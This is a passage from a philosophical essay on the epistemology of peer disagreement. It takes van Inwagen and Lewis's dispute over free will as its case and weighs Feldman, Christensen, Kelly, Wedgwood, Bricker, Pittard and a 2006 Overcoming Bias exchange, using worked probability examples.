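To establish this, one would first have to show that Lewis had an apparent insight about free will. He defended compatibilism with arguments and may never have thought of his position in these terms. But he seems to have been willing to hold views that he could not argue an opponent into. Phillip Bricker, a philosopher who disagreed with Lewis about possible worlds, gave two examples in a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2006. Lewis thought he was justified in believing that contradictions are never true, although catching someone who denies this in a contradiction does no good. The other example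 is Newcomb's problem, in which a person may take one box or two after a predictor has filled them according to what it expected the person to do. Lewis firmly favored taking both, and was convinced that no argument would move a diehard on the other side. Bricker does not mention free will, but it is easy to imagine Lewis taking the same attitude there.

One would also have to compare how far each man could trust his apparent insights about free will. Lewis found an ambiguity that van Inwagen had missed, and van Inwagen once accepted an invalid rule of inference. But van Inwagen spent much more of his career on free will. None of this comes close to measuring how often either man's apparent insights on the subject are true.

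Strictly speaking, nobody has shown that the two were equally justified. Diego Machuca, in a book on disagreement and skepticism, stresses how little people in real disputes know about their own reliability or their opponents', and concludes that personal information and self-trust can rarely break the symmetry in one's own favor. The same ignorance makes it hard to prove that two people are equals, but that does not help van Inwagen much. If my clock and my neighbor's show different times, and I have no idea which is more reliable, I can't prove that they are equally reliable, but I still have no reason to trust mine over my neighbor's.

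### Feldman's argument

Richard Feldman's version of the objection does not require proof that the two sides are equal. *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007) begins with a course he had taught on rationality and religion, in which students who disagreed about God told one another that reasonable people could disagree. Feldman asks whether peers who have shared their evidence can each keep their own belief and also regard the other's as reasonable. He counts a belief as reasonable only if adequate evidence supports it, so avoiding obvious blunders is not enough.

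One defense of the students is very close to van Inwagen's guess. Perhaps nobody ever shares all their evidence, and each side has, besides the arguments, a private sense or "insight" that the arguments favor its own view. Feldman grants that such a sense is evidence. He then describes two people at a window overlooking a college quad. They have equally good eyesight, and each knows the other to be honest. One seems to see the dean in the middle of the quad, and the other seems to see nobody there. Before they speak, each is reasonable in believing what he seems to see. Once they tell each other what they see, each knows that something has gone wrong with one of them, but neither has any reason to think it is the other. Feldman says that both should suspend judgment.

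He explains this with the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence". If I learn that you have evidence for a claim, I gain some evidence for it, even if you can't show me yours. So if van Inwagen knows that Lewis has an apparent insight too, he cannot count only his own. To go on believing as before, he needs a reason to think that Lewis's is the defective one, other than that it isn't his own.

In Feldman's second example, one detective has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime, and another has equally strong evidence that Righty did. Only one suspect can be guilty. When each detective learns what evidence the other has, neither may go on believing in the guilt of his original suspect merely because he found that evidence first. Van Inwagen's comparison with the hidden document fails because the woman who found proof that Jane was a fraud could ignore her friend's opinion, knowing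 that he had nothing comparable. Van Inwagen is more like someone who has found one document and learned that Lewis has found another that points the other way, when neither can show his document to the other.

Some philosophers put more trust in a claim if it still seems obvious after they meet someone who denies it. Feldman quotes Gideon Rosen, who holds that if cruelty still strikes me as plainly wrong after I have met people who prize it, I have a powerful reason to think it wrong. Feldman replies that a conviction which survives such a meeting is more likely to show stubbornness. He agrees that the defender of cruelty is mistaken, but he expects that discussing that person's other beliefs in detail would reveal enough oddities to make the whole outlook suspect. Most philosophers find Lewis's view of possible worlds very odd, but van Inwagen never took it as a sign of poor judgment, so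 he can hardly use it to discount Lewis's view on free will.

Feldman also considers whether each side may reasonably think the other suffers from a kind of cognitive blindness. He answers that anyone with reasons for thinking so can state them, and that discussion will then show either who the experts are or that nobody can tell. This does not settle van Inwagen's case, because his sense that Lewis is missing something might be as hard to convey as the insight itself. But Lewis might have an equally incommunicable sense that van Inwagen is missing something, so the objection applies to these feelings too.

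*Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* (2013) objects that completely shared evidence is unrealistic in disputes like these, because people with different starting points will disagree about what the evidence is and how much each part should count. This is true, but Feldman's argument about insight was meant for people who have not shared all their evidence. It requires only that each knows roughly what the other's private evidence supports.

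Ralph Wedgwood's reply would let both sides keep their views even if their grounds were equally good. In Feldman and Warfield's summary of his chapter in their collection, he holds that it is rational to have a fundamental trust in one's own moral intuitions, and impossible to trust another person's in the same way. Wedgwood is writing about morality, but the thought extends naturally to metaphysics. My own intuitions move me directly, whereas I know of yours only as facts about you. But this difference doesn't make my intuitions more likely to be true. The viewer at the window also has his own visual experience and only a report of his companion's, and it still seems wrong for him to insist that the dean is there.

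Feldman thinks that people should suspend judgment "at least for some range of hard cases", but he does not say exactly which. He allows that in some religious disputes the evidence may favor one side. He also says that people can keep arguing for what seems true to them, since this may help the search for truth. So even if Feldman is right, van Inwagen could have kept defending incompatibilism in print, though he would not have been justified in believing it.

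### The independence requirement

Feldman says that van Inwagen needs a reason to favor his own insight. David Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* helps to clarify what kind of reason would be enough. Christensen thinks that conciliatory and steadfast views divide mainly over a principle he calls Independence. Under this principle, when I decide how much weight to give someone's belief about a question, in order to settle whether to change my own, I must not rely on the reasoning that led me to my belief.

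Christensen illustrates the principle with two friends who split a restaurant bill after adding a 20 percent tip. One gets $43 a head and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, a calculator showed each to be right equally often. Neither seems tired, and neither has had more wine than the other. If the first friend says, "It's $43, so you've made a mistake, so I can ignore your answer", he is using the disputed sum to discredit the only person who has checked it. A layman could use the same reasoning to dismiss a whole field of experts.

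Adding that he really did get $43 would not help him. Christensen points out that if my reliable friend also gets $43, I should become more confident, and if she gets $45, less confident. But I learn nothing new by reflecting that I got $43 myself, because that is the result I want to check. Torrey Wang makes a similar point in *The Total Evidence View as a Case for Conciliationism*. If a poll on whose economic views are best for the country is tied, Barack Obama does not break the tie by voting for himself.

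The feeling of seeing clearly is no better as a check. Christensen imagines taking part in trials of a drug that damages algebraic reasoning but leaves the person feeling as lucid as ever. In recordings of earlier sessions, he sees himself heatedly defending plainly wrong conclusions. If he then takes a pill that has a 50 percent chance of being the drug, he should be much less confident than usual in his next answer, however clear it seems.

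An appeal to insight can satisfy Independence, but only as a claim that van Inwagen's apparent insights are more reliable than Lewis's. If van Inwagen reasons that incompatibilism is true, that he sees this, and that Lewis must therefore be missing something, his case against Lewis begins with the disputed thesis. He would do better to start from a fact about himself that Lewis could accept, namely that incompatibilism strikes him as evident in a certain way. If he also had good grounds for thinking that what strikes him in this way is nearly always true, and that Lewis's convictions are less reliable, he could discount Lewis's opinion without assuming anything about free will.

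Thomas Kelly, who opposes strict conciliatory views, objects that following them means discarding the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports 20 percent confidence in a claim. One person, Right, reaches 20 percent, while her peer, Wrong, reaches 80. If they split the difference, both end at 50, and it no longer seems to matter that Right had judged correctly. Christensen replies that it still matters. Wrong had a second reason to revise his opinion, because he had misjudged the evidence from the start, and his new opinion still reflects that mistake. Right reasoned well and then reasonably took account of further evidence, Wrong's disagreement, which happened to be misleading. On this view, even if van Inwagen had an insight, Lewis's dissent should have lowered his confidence. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, because it requires someone who sees the truth to treat his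 insight as a possible mistake.

### What the odds depend on

Suppose that van Inwagen's apparent insights into philosophical questions are right 70 percent of the time, and that he had no reason to favor either side of the free will question before his apparent insight about it. That apparent insight gives him odds of 7 to 3 that incompatibilism is true. Now he learns that Lewis has an apparent insight that compatibilism is true, and that Lewis's apparent insights are also right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that van Inwagen is right and Lewis is wrong is 0.7 × 0.3, the same as the chance that Lewis is right and van Inwagen is wrong. So van Inwagen is back to even odds.

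If van Inwagen's apparent insights are right 90 percent of the time and Lewis's only 70 percent, the chance that only van Inwagen is right is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the chance that only Lewis is right is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The odds are 27 to 7 in van Inwagen's favor, so he may be about 79 percent confident of incompatibilism. Lewis's dissent lowers his confidence by eleven points, but he can still reasonably believe his view. The objection therefore does not defeat every appeal to insight, even when the opponent is sincere and very able.

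If Lewis accepted the same two figures, he too should become 79 percent confident of incompatibilism, and the dispute would be over. So if both men handle the odds correctly and still disagree, they must disagree about how reliable their apparent insights are or how plausible incompatibilism was to begin with. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that a person who regards an adviser as a peer should give the adviser's conclusions the same weight as his own. Someone who considers his own insight 90 percent reliable and his opponent's 70 percent denies that they are peers about this question, even if they are equals in general ability. Van Inwagen's wording allows this, since he says only that Lewis is at least as well qualified by external criteria.

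Van Inwagen then has to support the 90 percent with a track record on questions that something other than his own conviction has settled, and he needs a reason to think he is similarly reliable about free will. He can't count how often he was right in past disputes with Lewis if he decides who was right by consulting his own opinions, because he would give himself a perfect score, and Lewis could do the same. The unusual strength of his conviction about free will helps only if his unusually strong convictions have proved unusually reliable.

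Van Inwagen should also allow for doubt about how reliable his apparent insights are. If he thinks it equally likely that they are right 90 percent of the time and 70 percent of the time, he should use 80 percent in the calculation. With Lewis's reliability at 70 percent, the odds in favor of incompatibilism are then 0.8 × 0.3 to 0.2 × 0.7, or 24 to 14, and van Inwagen's confidence should be about 63 percent. He would then lean only slightly toward incompatibilism, with far less confidence than he expresses.

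### When only one side claims an insight

Lewis might have said that he had no special insight and simply found van Inwagen's argument unconvincing. Van Inwagen's apparent insight would not necessarily give him an advantage. The viewer at Feldman's window who sees nobody on the quad doesn't report any special vision either, but his failure to see the dean matters because a person with good eyesight would almost certainly see a man standing in an open space. If the dispute were about a small bird in a thick hedge, the person who saw it could reasonably keep his belief even though his companion didn't see it.

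For philosophical insight, the answer depends on how often an able person would have it if the thesis were true. Suppose that able philosophers who consider a thesis have an apparent insight into it 70 percent of the time if it is true and 30 percent of the time if it is false. Van Inwagen's apparent insight then gives odds of 7 to 3 for incompatibilism, but Lewis's lack of one gives odds of 3 to 7, so the two cancel out. Now suppose that such insights are rare, occurring 7 percent of the time if the thesis is true and 3 percent if it is false. Van Inwagen's apparent insight still gives odds of 7 to 3, but Lewis's lack of one gives 93 to 97, which is almost no evidence, so van Inwagen may remain about 69 percent confident.

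If the insight is rare, van Inwagen need not worry that most philosophers fail to share it. Rarity would also fit the suggestion that the insight depends on a neural quirk. But Lewis studied the arguments for years and concluded that compatibilism is true, which is more than failing to have an insight. If the conclusions he reached in this way are right 70 percent of the time, this one counts against van Inwagen exactly as much as an apparent insight with the same record would. A philosopher should not gain an advantage over a careful opponent merely by calling his own conviction an insight.

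### The exchange on Overcoming Bias

In late 2006, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, brought the dispute to a wider audience with his post *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis* on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic errors in thinking. He quoted van Inwagen's passage about Lewis alongside one in which Bricker says of those who disagree with him that the light of reason "shines on me and not on them". Hanson called both clear examples of bias and said the two philosophers should admit that their case was weak, or at least be much less certain.

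Hanson described van Inwagen as disagreeing with someone much smarter, and later said van Inwagen had admitted that the explicit arguments favored Lewis. Van Inwagen had admitted only that Lewis was formidable and understood the arguments. One commenter on Overcoming Bias remarked that the post could equally have warned people against disagreeing with van Inwagen, because the two were equals by every external measure. This corrects Hanson but doesn't justify van Inwagen's confidence, since two equals who disagree are equally likely to be right. But if van Inwagen should have been less certain, so should Lewis, and Hanson's post criticizes only the people who disagreed with Lewis.

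Bricker protested that he had spent more than 16,000 words defending his view. He thought that refusing to examine the other side's arguments is an objectionable bias, but that continuing to believe after examining them is not, or at least not obviously, even if one can't prove one's assumptions to everyone. Hanson thought van Inwagen was in the better position, because van Inwagen at least appealed to evidence that was hard to communicate, while Bricker accepted that people with exactly the same evidence as him could believe the opposite.

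Another contributor, whom the others addressed as Nick S, answered Hanson in a post called *Reasonable Disagreement*. He argued on van Inwagen's behalf that philosophers must have incommunicable beliefs, because the beliefs they can communicate don't adequately explain why they disagree about many important questions. Incommunicable beliefs are insights when they are true. He saw no reason to think that philosophers are irrational, and held that van Inwagen and Lewis are both justified relative to the evidence each has. That evidence includes states that are either real insights or errors that they can't distinguish from insights. Nothing they have been able to say to each other has exposed an error, so he concluded that they can reasonably disagree.

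The weak point in this argument is the assumption that both men are justified. They may well have been before they learned of each other's views, but Feldman asks whether they still are afterwards. On this argument, neither man can distinguish his insights from his errors, so van Inwagen has no reason to think that the insight is his. At most it would show that both may keep their views, not that van Inwagen has better grounds than Lewis.

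In the comments on *Reasonable Disagreement*, Nick S offered a more interesting defense. He said that on an abstract question, van Inwagen can take account of Lewis's disagreement only by considering Lewis's reasons. The bare fact that Lewis disagrees has no content that bears on the question, he argued, and adding it as a premise to either man's argument would accomplish nothing. Hanson replied that another person's conclusion can be a clue to errors in one's own analysis. Hanson was right. In the restaurant case, although "My friend got $45" is not a premise in any calculation of the bill, it is a good reason for me to doubt that I calculated correctly.

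Hanson also explained what could justify van Inwagen in standing firm. He called an unexplained impression a hunch if it seems to the person to rest on good grounds, and a powerful hunch if those grounds seem unusually strong. If van Inwagen had a powerful hunch and Lewis an ordinary one, van Inwagen could tell Lewis so, and Lewis should then change his mind. Van Inwagen would be conveying how strong his insight was without conveying the insight itself. This works only if each man can judge the strength of his own hunch and the other believes his report. But Lewis might reasonably doubt that van Inwagen could tell a powerful hunch from an ordinary one that he was especially attached to.

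Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the blog's main contributors, argued in the comments on Hanson's post that van Inwagen's mistake was more than stubbornness. Yudkowsky said that if someone has an insight he can't communicate, he doesn't understand something about how his own mind is handling the problem, and he shouldn't trust the intuition until he knows where it comes from. But adopting Lewis's opinion wouldn't help him, because he would be just as confused as before. Yudkowsky thought Lewis's work was also unfinished if Lewis couldn't explain what in human psychology produces van Inwagen's intuition. He also asked Hanson what evidence there was that the explicit reasoning in philosophical papers is more reliable than a feeling of insight. Hanson answered that it need not be, and that the question was what grounds van Inwagen had for thinking his hidden reasoning was better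 than Lewis's.

Unlike the objection from symmetry, Yudkowsky's criticism would apply to van Inwagen even if nobody disagreed with him. But the criticism is too strong as a general rule. Van Inwagen can't explain how he recognizes his wife's anger either, but he is entitled to trust that judgment if it usually proves correct. He has no comparable record for intuitions about free will, so an explanation of why he has the intuition might be the best available evidence of whether to trust it. If that explanation had nothing to do with whether incompatibilism is true, he would have good reason to trust the intuition less.

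Yudkowsky also pressed Nick S to show that philosophers who disagree do so reasonably. He pointed out that many known fallacies feel reasonable to the people who commit them. Yudkowsky and Hanson relied on Bayesian models, in which a person revises probabilities by fixed rules as evidence comes in. They also relied on results that they took to rule out reasonable disagreement between honest people who know each other's opinions. Nick S replied that people do reasonably disagree, so if the models imply that they can't, the models are wrong. Neither side had a premise that the other accepted, and their dispute about disagreement ended in much the same deadlock as the one about free will.

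The most direct defense of van Inwagen came from a commenter whom the others called Guy. He objected to describing van Inwagen as having a hunch. Van Inwagen believes that incompatibilism is true, and Guy held that he may use that belief as a premise, both in his philosophy and in concluding that Lewis is mistaken. Guy admitted that this sounds too easy, and Christensen's principle forbids it. Hanson compared it to giving oneself the benefit of the doubt about one's own morality, which people usually recognize as a bias. But Guy's point was that van Inwagen actually has the insight, and that Lewis's disagreement alone does not oblige him to treat it as only an impression of insight.

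## The reply that only one side sees the truth

The argument from symmetry assumes that Lewis had as good a reason for compatibilism as van Inwagen had for incompatibilism. One can deny this. Both men may report, with equal sincerity and confidence, that the truth about free will is evident to them, while one of them sees it and the other only has the feeling of seeing it. If the seeing justifies the belief, rather than the feeling that both men share, then one man has better grounds, even though neither can show the other who that is. Guy defended van Inwagen in roughly this way on Overcoming Bias.

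We accept such differences elsewhere. A woman looking at a lake and a man looking at a mirage may describe their experiences in the same words, but it is natural to say that seeing the water gives her a reason, which he lacks, to believe it is there.

A real insight must also be more than a true belief, and it is hard to say how much more. A common test of knowledge is whether the belief could easily have been false. In "The Moral Evil Demons", his chapter in Feldman and Warfield's collection, Ralph Wedgwood points out that a basic moral claim, if true, is true in all but the most remote possibilities, so a true belief in it passes the simple version of this test. Incompatibilism, if true, is presumably a necessary truth, and in that case even someone who adopted it by tossing a coin would pass. A stricter version requires that a similar method could not easily have produced a false belief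 about a similar question. The coin toss fails that version, and nobody knows whether van Inwagen's apparent insights about free will pass it.

### A case with a right answer

It helps to have an example in which we know who is right. A doctor has written to Kim, and Kim has written to a man who isn't a doctor. It follows that some doctor has written to someone who isn't a doctor, because if Kim is a doctor, Kim has done so, and if Kim isn't, the doctor who wrote to Kim has.

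Suppose that Nora sees at once that the conclusion follows but can't say why. Sam is equally sure that it doesn't follow, because nobody has told them whether Kim is a doctor. Each has been right about nine in ten puzzles of this kind, and each knows the other's record and confidence. By Feldman and Christensen's reasoning, both should now consider the two answers equally likely. A defender of van Inwagen wants to say that Nora may keep her view because she, unlike Sam, sees a real entailment.

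Nora is in a better position than van Inwagen is in the dispute about free will, because she will probably find the words within a minute, which will end her dispute with Sam. To make the cases more alike, we have to suppose that she never finds them, or that Sam listens to her explanation, understands each sentence and still isn't persuaded.

### Knowledge without better evidence

Bricker gives the boldest version of this reply in *Absolute Actuality and the Plurality of Worlds* (2006). He agrees with Lewis that other possible worlds exist and are as concrete as ours, but disagrees about what makes our world the actual one. Lewis thinks "actual" works much like "here", so the inhabitants of every world are right to call their own world actual, and no world is special. Bricker thinks there is a real difference between actual things and merely possible ones. Lewis objected that there would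 then be merely possible people with exactly our evidence who wrongly believe they are actual, so we couldn't know that we aren't among them.

Bricker accepts that these merely possible people would share our evidence, concepts and powers of reasoning. He answers that knowledge sometimes also requires the right perspective, which we have and they lack. On the version of his theory he prefers, my concept of actuality includes the thought that I am actual, and it picks out a genuine property. When a merely possible person uses the same concept, it picks out nothing, and she cannot discover this.

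Bricker calls himself an "unabashed epistemic chauvinist". He means his beliefs can amount to knowledge even if someone with the same evidence, concepts and powers of reasoning believes the opposite and no rational argument could change that person's mind. He applies this to his colleagues as well as merely possible people. He claims to know that no statement is true together with its denial, although some able philosophers, called dialetheists, think a few are. He also claims to know that merely possible things exist, which most philosophers deny.

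Bricker does not extend this privilege to every belief. He admits that in the strictest sense he doesn't know that he isn't a brain in a vat, since such a brain could have all his evidence. No one can learn that he has won a lottery, either, by inventing a concept of the winner with "I am the winner" built into it. Bricker is concerned with *a priori* knowledge, which doesn't rest on experience, and he thinks rejecting chauvinism there would lead to skepticism about all of it.

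Bricker can state his whole position, and he expects his opponents to understand it and remain unmoved. He doesn't need an insight that counts as evidence, or any content that he can't put into words. Taking the same approach would spare van Inwagen from supposing that he had evidence Lewis lacked, but it leaves open what Lewis lacked instead. In the case of actuality, Bricker can say that the other people's perspective is flawed because they are merely possible. But his colleagues are as actual as he is, and he infers from their error that they are badly placed.

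His argument from skepticism also supports his example of the law of non-contradiction much better than his example of merely possible donkeys. Giving up the law would disturb nearly everything else we believe, but a philosopher can suspend judgment about merely possible donkeys, or about incompatibilism, without doubting any logic or arithmetic.

### Reading the shared evidence correctly

Thomas Kelly gives a more ordinary account of how two equals can come to differ. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), he imagines two people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging evidence, but who reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Their positions are symmetrical until they judge it. Kelly argues that assuming they are still symmetrical afterwards begs the question, because one of them may have judged the evidence well and the other badly, which is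 plainly relevant to whose opinion deserves credit. The one who judged well needn't think she is the better judge in general, just as a chess player can decisively beat an opponent of equal strength.

So if the evidence supports Nora's answer, she is reasonable and Sam isn't, although he would defend himself in the same words. Her insight doesn't have to be incommunicable, because it is just a correct reading of the shared evidence. But on Kelly's account, if the arguments favor incompatibilism, then Lewis was unreasonable to reject it, and van Inwagen was never willing to say that.

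Kelly also answers the mathematical results that Hanson and Yudkowsky cited against reasonable disagreement. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people cannot knowingly disagree if they start with the same probabilities, revise them by Bayes's rule, and have common knowledge of each other's opinions. Kelly points out that starting with the same probabilities amounts to agreeing in advance about what any evidence would show. People who have the same evidence and still disagree don't meet that condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

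Kelly's positive argument is that actual disagreement matters no more than possible disagreement. If a tyrant had killed everyone who favored taking one box in Newcomb's problem, the resulting agreement on two boxes would be worthless as evidence. Suppose instead that everyone who had studied the problem happened to favor one box, though the arguments on each side were the same as ours. Kelly thinks that a student in that world should judge by the quality of the arguments and reach the same view as a student in our divided one, since she can see that able people could have gone the other way.

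This argument is less convincing than it first appears. When nobody interferes, what people believe usually depends on how good their reasons are. The tyrant breaks that connection, so we learn nothing from the survivors' agreement. When I work out my share of a restaurant bill, I'm not troubled that a competent friend could have got a different figure, since a competent person could make a mistake on any sum, but I am troubled if she actually got one, since competent people seldom make mistakes.

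### Trusting one's own intuitions

Wedgwood considers moral disagreements between people who are equally rational and equally well informed about the facts. They disagree because their intuitions differ, and at least one of them has misleading intuitions that further reflection won't correct. The cause might be upbringing, culture or character. Wedgwood calls any such cause a moral evil demon, after the demon Descartes imagined deceiving his senses, and he thinks moral evil demons, unlike Descartes's, probably exist.

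He nevertheless denies that we must suspend judgment whenever we lack independent grounds for trusting ourselves over our opponents. He sees no need for a special rule about other people's opinions, which he treats as information like any other. Their significance, like that of the color of a piece of litmus paper, depends on what we already had reason to believe. Nora might have thought Sam likely to be right because she expected him to say that the conclusion follows. If he says it doesn't, and she finds that answer clearly wrong, she may have a reason to think less of his judgment.

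Wedgwood claims this can happen even if she had thought Sam exactly as likely to be right as she was. That can't be so if both are sure to take a side, because when two people who are equally likely to be right disagree, each has an even chance of being right.

His point does hold if Nora is already more confident of her own answer. Suppose that after seeing the puzzle she is 99 percent sure of her answer, and she thinks Sam has a 90 percent chance of getting it right, whatever the answer is. If Sam then disagrees, the odds in her favor are 0.99 × 0.1 to 0.01 × 0.9, or 11 to 1, so she should still be about 92 percent confident. His point therefore depends on whether she may use the 99 percent figure, given that she has been right about only nine in ten such puzzles. Under Christensen's independence principle she may not, because the figure comes from the reasoning in dispute.

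Wedgwood thinks Nora may keep her view, because her own intuition guides her directly and Sam's can't. She attends to the puzzle, thinks the conclusion follows, notices that Sam denies it, and concludes that he is probably wrong. She doesn't argue that she is probably right because she is Nora and Sam isn't.

Nobody else's intuition can guide a person in this way, so every intuition is in a sense incommunicable in principle, just as every headache is. But Nora's intuition doesn't have to be hard to put into words, and it doesn't have to be correct. Wedgwood assumes that what it is rational to believe depends only on a person's internal mental states, and he excludes states whose content must be true, such as knowledge. Insight is also such a state, so on his view Sam, who is guided by a false intuition, may be just as rational as Nora. Wedgwood's account would let van Inwagen and Lewis keep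 their opposing views, but it gives van Inwagen no advantage for being the one who sees the truth.

### Insight as grounds for taking sides

John Pittard gives real insight the role that van Inwagen wanted it to have. His book *Disagreement, Deference, and Religious Commitment* (2020) answers an argument that no one who knows about both religious disagreement and the argument itself has a justified religious outlook. As Thurow explains in *Explaining Rationalist Weak Conciliationism* (2023), the argument presupposes that people must defend their outlook with reasons independent of the dispute, which Pittard denies. Michael Pope's review of the book describes Pittard's position as a weak form of conciliationism, because it does not demand strict impartiality in every case. Pittard allows what he calls partisan justification, in which a person favors her own side because of the merits of the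 case as she sees them. She can have this justification if and only if she has rational insight into the disputed claim.

On this view, Nora is entitled to favor her answer, but Sam isn't entitled to favor his, however strongly it appeals to him. Her insight has to be genuine, but it needn't be incommunicable. If she could convey it to Sam, though, they would soon stop disagreeing. So an insight that is still in dispute after years of discussion between able people will usually be one that nobody has managed to convey.

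Pittard argues in part that impartiality may be impossible in religion, because questions about God can't be cleanly separated from questions about who is qualified to judge them. For example, if God makes himself known to people who pray, they are better judges of whether he exists, but if there is no God, they may be worse ones. This argument applies only partly to free will. Van Inwagen and Lewis might have disagreed about how far to trust intuitions about ability, but they agreed that a good judge needs logical skill, care and knowledge of the arguments, and that they both had these.

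Pittard has also examined the analogy between people's judgments and instrument readings, which makes conciliatory views attractive. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly describes two equally reliable thermometers, one reading 68 degrees and the other 72. He agrees that neither owner should trust his own thermometer merely because it is his, but denies that the same holds for people's judgments in general. Pittard argues in *Fundamental disagreements and the limits of instrumentalism* that conciliationists have good reason to treat our inclinations to believe like instrument readings. But he thinks that this supports strong demands to conciliate only in superficial disagreements, and that the demands weaken when the two sides have different starting points. This is presumably because nobody can judge an instrument's reliability without relying on some starting points.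 Van Inwagen and Lewis shared most of theirs, but perhaps not the one that mattered to their dispute, which is whether it is incredible that someone could do something that a miracle would have had to precede.

Several philosophers have questioned how far insight can justify keeping one's view. Bogardus and Burton (2023), in *Some Reluctant Skepticism about Rational Insight*, admire Pittard's book but have doubts about its account of rational insight, and Thurow argues that Pittard's view is hard to explain. The restaurant bill illustrates one difficulty. If doing a sum in one's head gives rational insight into the answer, then whichever friend did it correctly may ignore the other's figure, which most people find absurd. If it doesn't, Pittard has to say what Nora has that that friend lacks. Kvanvig's *Pittard on Religious Disagreement* (2023) raises a problem for one premise of the skeptical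 argument, a premise Pittard accepts. It holds that a person's religious outlook is justified only if she has justification for thinking that most of her religious beliefs come from a reliable process. If the premise is false, a believer may not need to establish her own reliability.

### Advice that cannot be followed

None of this seems to help Nora decide what to believe. If someone tells her to keep her view provided that her insight is real, she will keep it, and Sam will keep his after following the same advice just as carefully. The advice looks useless to anyone who wants to know whether he is right, because he can follow it correctly only if he already is.

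Kelly answers that "here as elsewhere, life is difficult". We should all believe what our evidence supports, and we are all very fallible about what that is, but nobody concludes that we should believe something else. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that sound advice must be impossible to misapply. Advice to split the difference with one's peers can also be misapplied, because people make mistakes about who their peers are.

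Kelly's reply is weaker against the narrower complaint that standing firm, as a policy for disagreements between equals, is worse for both sides. Nora and Sam know in advance that when they disagree, each will be right only about half the time. Suppose they disagree about a hundred puzzles and each stays 90 percent confident in their own answer. We can score each belief by the square of its distance from the truth, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. A correct answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.41. If they had both moved to 50 percent every time, they would have averaged 0.25.

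A defender of Kelly can say that we asked about Nora's belief in this one case, where standing firm earns her 0.01. That is true, but only someone who already knows the solution can tell that she should stand firm here.

Bricker says that having the right perspective is "accessible to whoever has it", which suggests a better reply. Even if Sam can't tell that he lacks an insight, Nora may still be able to tell that she has one. A dreamer may be unable to tell that he is dreaming, but I can still tell that I am awake. This is probably the best answer available to van Inwagen, and the symmetry argument doesn't refute it. But van Inwagen was in Sam's position when he accepted the invalid version of Beta, and he presumably couldn't tell at the time. To rely on Bricker's reply, he needs some reason to think his present state is different.

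Wedgwood avoids the difficulty by requiring that whatever makes a belief rational be able to guide the thinker directly. Nora's and Sam's intuitions can both do this, whether or not they are correct, so Wedgwood can't favor Nora merely because she is right.

### Whether a correct reasoner should give ground

Evidence that someone may have made a mistake seems to count against her even if she hasn't made one. If Nora had taken Christensen's pill, which might ruin her reasoning without her noticing, she should doubt her answer even if the pill had not affected her. Stewart Cohen argues similarly in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* that even a person whose confidence exactly matches her evidence should give a peer's opinion the same weight as her own. He is more tentative about people who have misjudged their evidence.

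Kelly replied to this line of thought in 2005. His reply considers a case where the shared evidence, E, really supports the disputed claim, H. When Nora and Sam compare notes, their evidence grows to include the fact that she believes H and he believes H is false. If the two opinions count equally, they cancel out, leaving E, which still favors H.

But Nora shouldn't count her own opinion as evidence. Kelly himself observes that when people list their reasons for a belief, they don't include the fact that they hold it. If Nora leaves her opinion out, nothing cancels Sam's. Suppose that E favors H by four to one and that Sam's dissent, taken separately, favors not-H by four to one. Together they leave her at even odds.

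Kelly also suggests that Sam's opinion may be redundant once Nora has his evidence. An insurance company charges teenagers more because they tend to drive recklessly, but if it knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, it could ignore his age. Kelly doesn't regard this as decisive, and it isn't, because the company has direct access to the facts about the driving, while Nora has only her own fallible judgment about what E supports. Sam's opinion bears on whether that judgment is correct.

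Her puzzle also shows why ideal support can't be all that matters. The standard rules of probability give anything that is true by logic alone a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. If Nora applied these rules strictly, she would ignore Sam and even a hundred professional logicians who agreed with him, which hardly anyone would advise. The same problem arises in the dispute over free will, to the extent that van Inwagen and Lewis disagreed about what follows from what.

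By 2010 Kelly had partly changed his position. On what he now called the Total Evidence View, the reasonable response depends on both the original evidence and what one's peers think. Nora may have to become less confident, but she needn't meet Sam halfway. Kelly still objects to giving both opinions equal weight regardless of the evidence. If two people badly misread weak evidence and end up 80 and 90 percent confident, averaging would make 85 percent reasonable for both, and a shared mistake shouldn't turn into a justified belief so easily. This example shows that the original evidence still matters, but not how far Nora should move. Philosophers are still working on how the two kinds of evidence combine, and the *Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Disagreement* (2024) includes a chapter on it by Chen and Worsnip.

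Pittard's weak conciliationism also allows Nora to lower her confidence somewhat. Bricker concedes less, holding that a disagreement need not undermine knowledge even if it persists after all the evidence and arguments have been presented.

### What the mistaken party may conclude

Someone with only an apparent insight will think that all these defenses apply to him. On the accounts of Bricker, Kelly and Pittard, he is wrong, and his misuse of a principle doesn't refute it. But van Inwagen can't assume that only other people misuse the principle, since he might be misusing it himself.

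Wedgwood accepts that the mistaken party may be entitled to his view. Each side can say that both are rational and that the other is wrong. But he does not think this excuses every stubborn person. He thinks I should trust a friend's moral intuitions over mine if we nearly always agree about moral questions and, in the few cases where we didn't, I eventually came to think that she was right. He would also distrust some intuitions because of their content. If he learned that he would one day admire the police for torturing suspects, he would conclude that his moral judgment was going to get worse. That seems right, but he relies on his present moral views to conclude this, and a person whose present views were corrupt could dismiss an improvement in the same way.

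Kelly faces the problem himself, since many philosophers he respects reject his view of disagreement. He keeps the view anyway, which the view itself permits. He then imagines giving it up one day because he can no longer bear being outnumbered, without having heard a good argument against it. He would now consider that a cowardly surrender. But after changing his mind, he would think he had responded rationally to his colleagues' opinions, so he expects to be able to congratulate himself either way. Kelly concludes that he shouldn't put much weight on the fact that his practice is consistent with his view.

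## Explaining the disagreement without special insight

Van Inwagen wanted his guess to explain why he and Lewis disagreed despite having the same arguments, and to justify him in keeping his own view. Several other accounts do at least one of these things without assuming that he had anything that Lewis lacked.

### Permissivism

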